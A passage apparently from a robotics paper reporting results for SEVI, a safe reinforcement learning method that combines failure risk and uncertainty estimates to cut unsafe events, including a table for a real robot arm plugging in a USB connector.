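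Across two simulated tasks and one real one, using both risk and uncertainty led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone therefore led to about 11% more unsafe events than risk alone. In these tasks, unfamiliarity was useful when added to a failure estimate, but worked slightly less well than the estimate when used by itself.

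The improvement was largest on the real task, in which a robot arm had to plug in a USB connector. The table shows averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL-style critic with the same recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

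SEVI's risk estimate alone did little better than the older critic, so most of the gain came from adding uncertainty. The gain was smaller in a simulated task where the arm had to carry a nut to a peg. SEVI had 310 unsafe events in that task, compared with 358 for the SQRL-style critic. SEVI also needs recorded failures to train its critic, and people guided the real arm through 200 recoveries from near-failures before learning began. The arm still averaged five unsafe events an hour.
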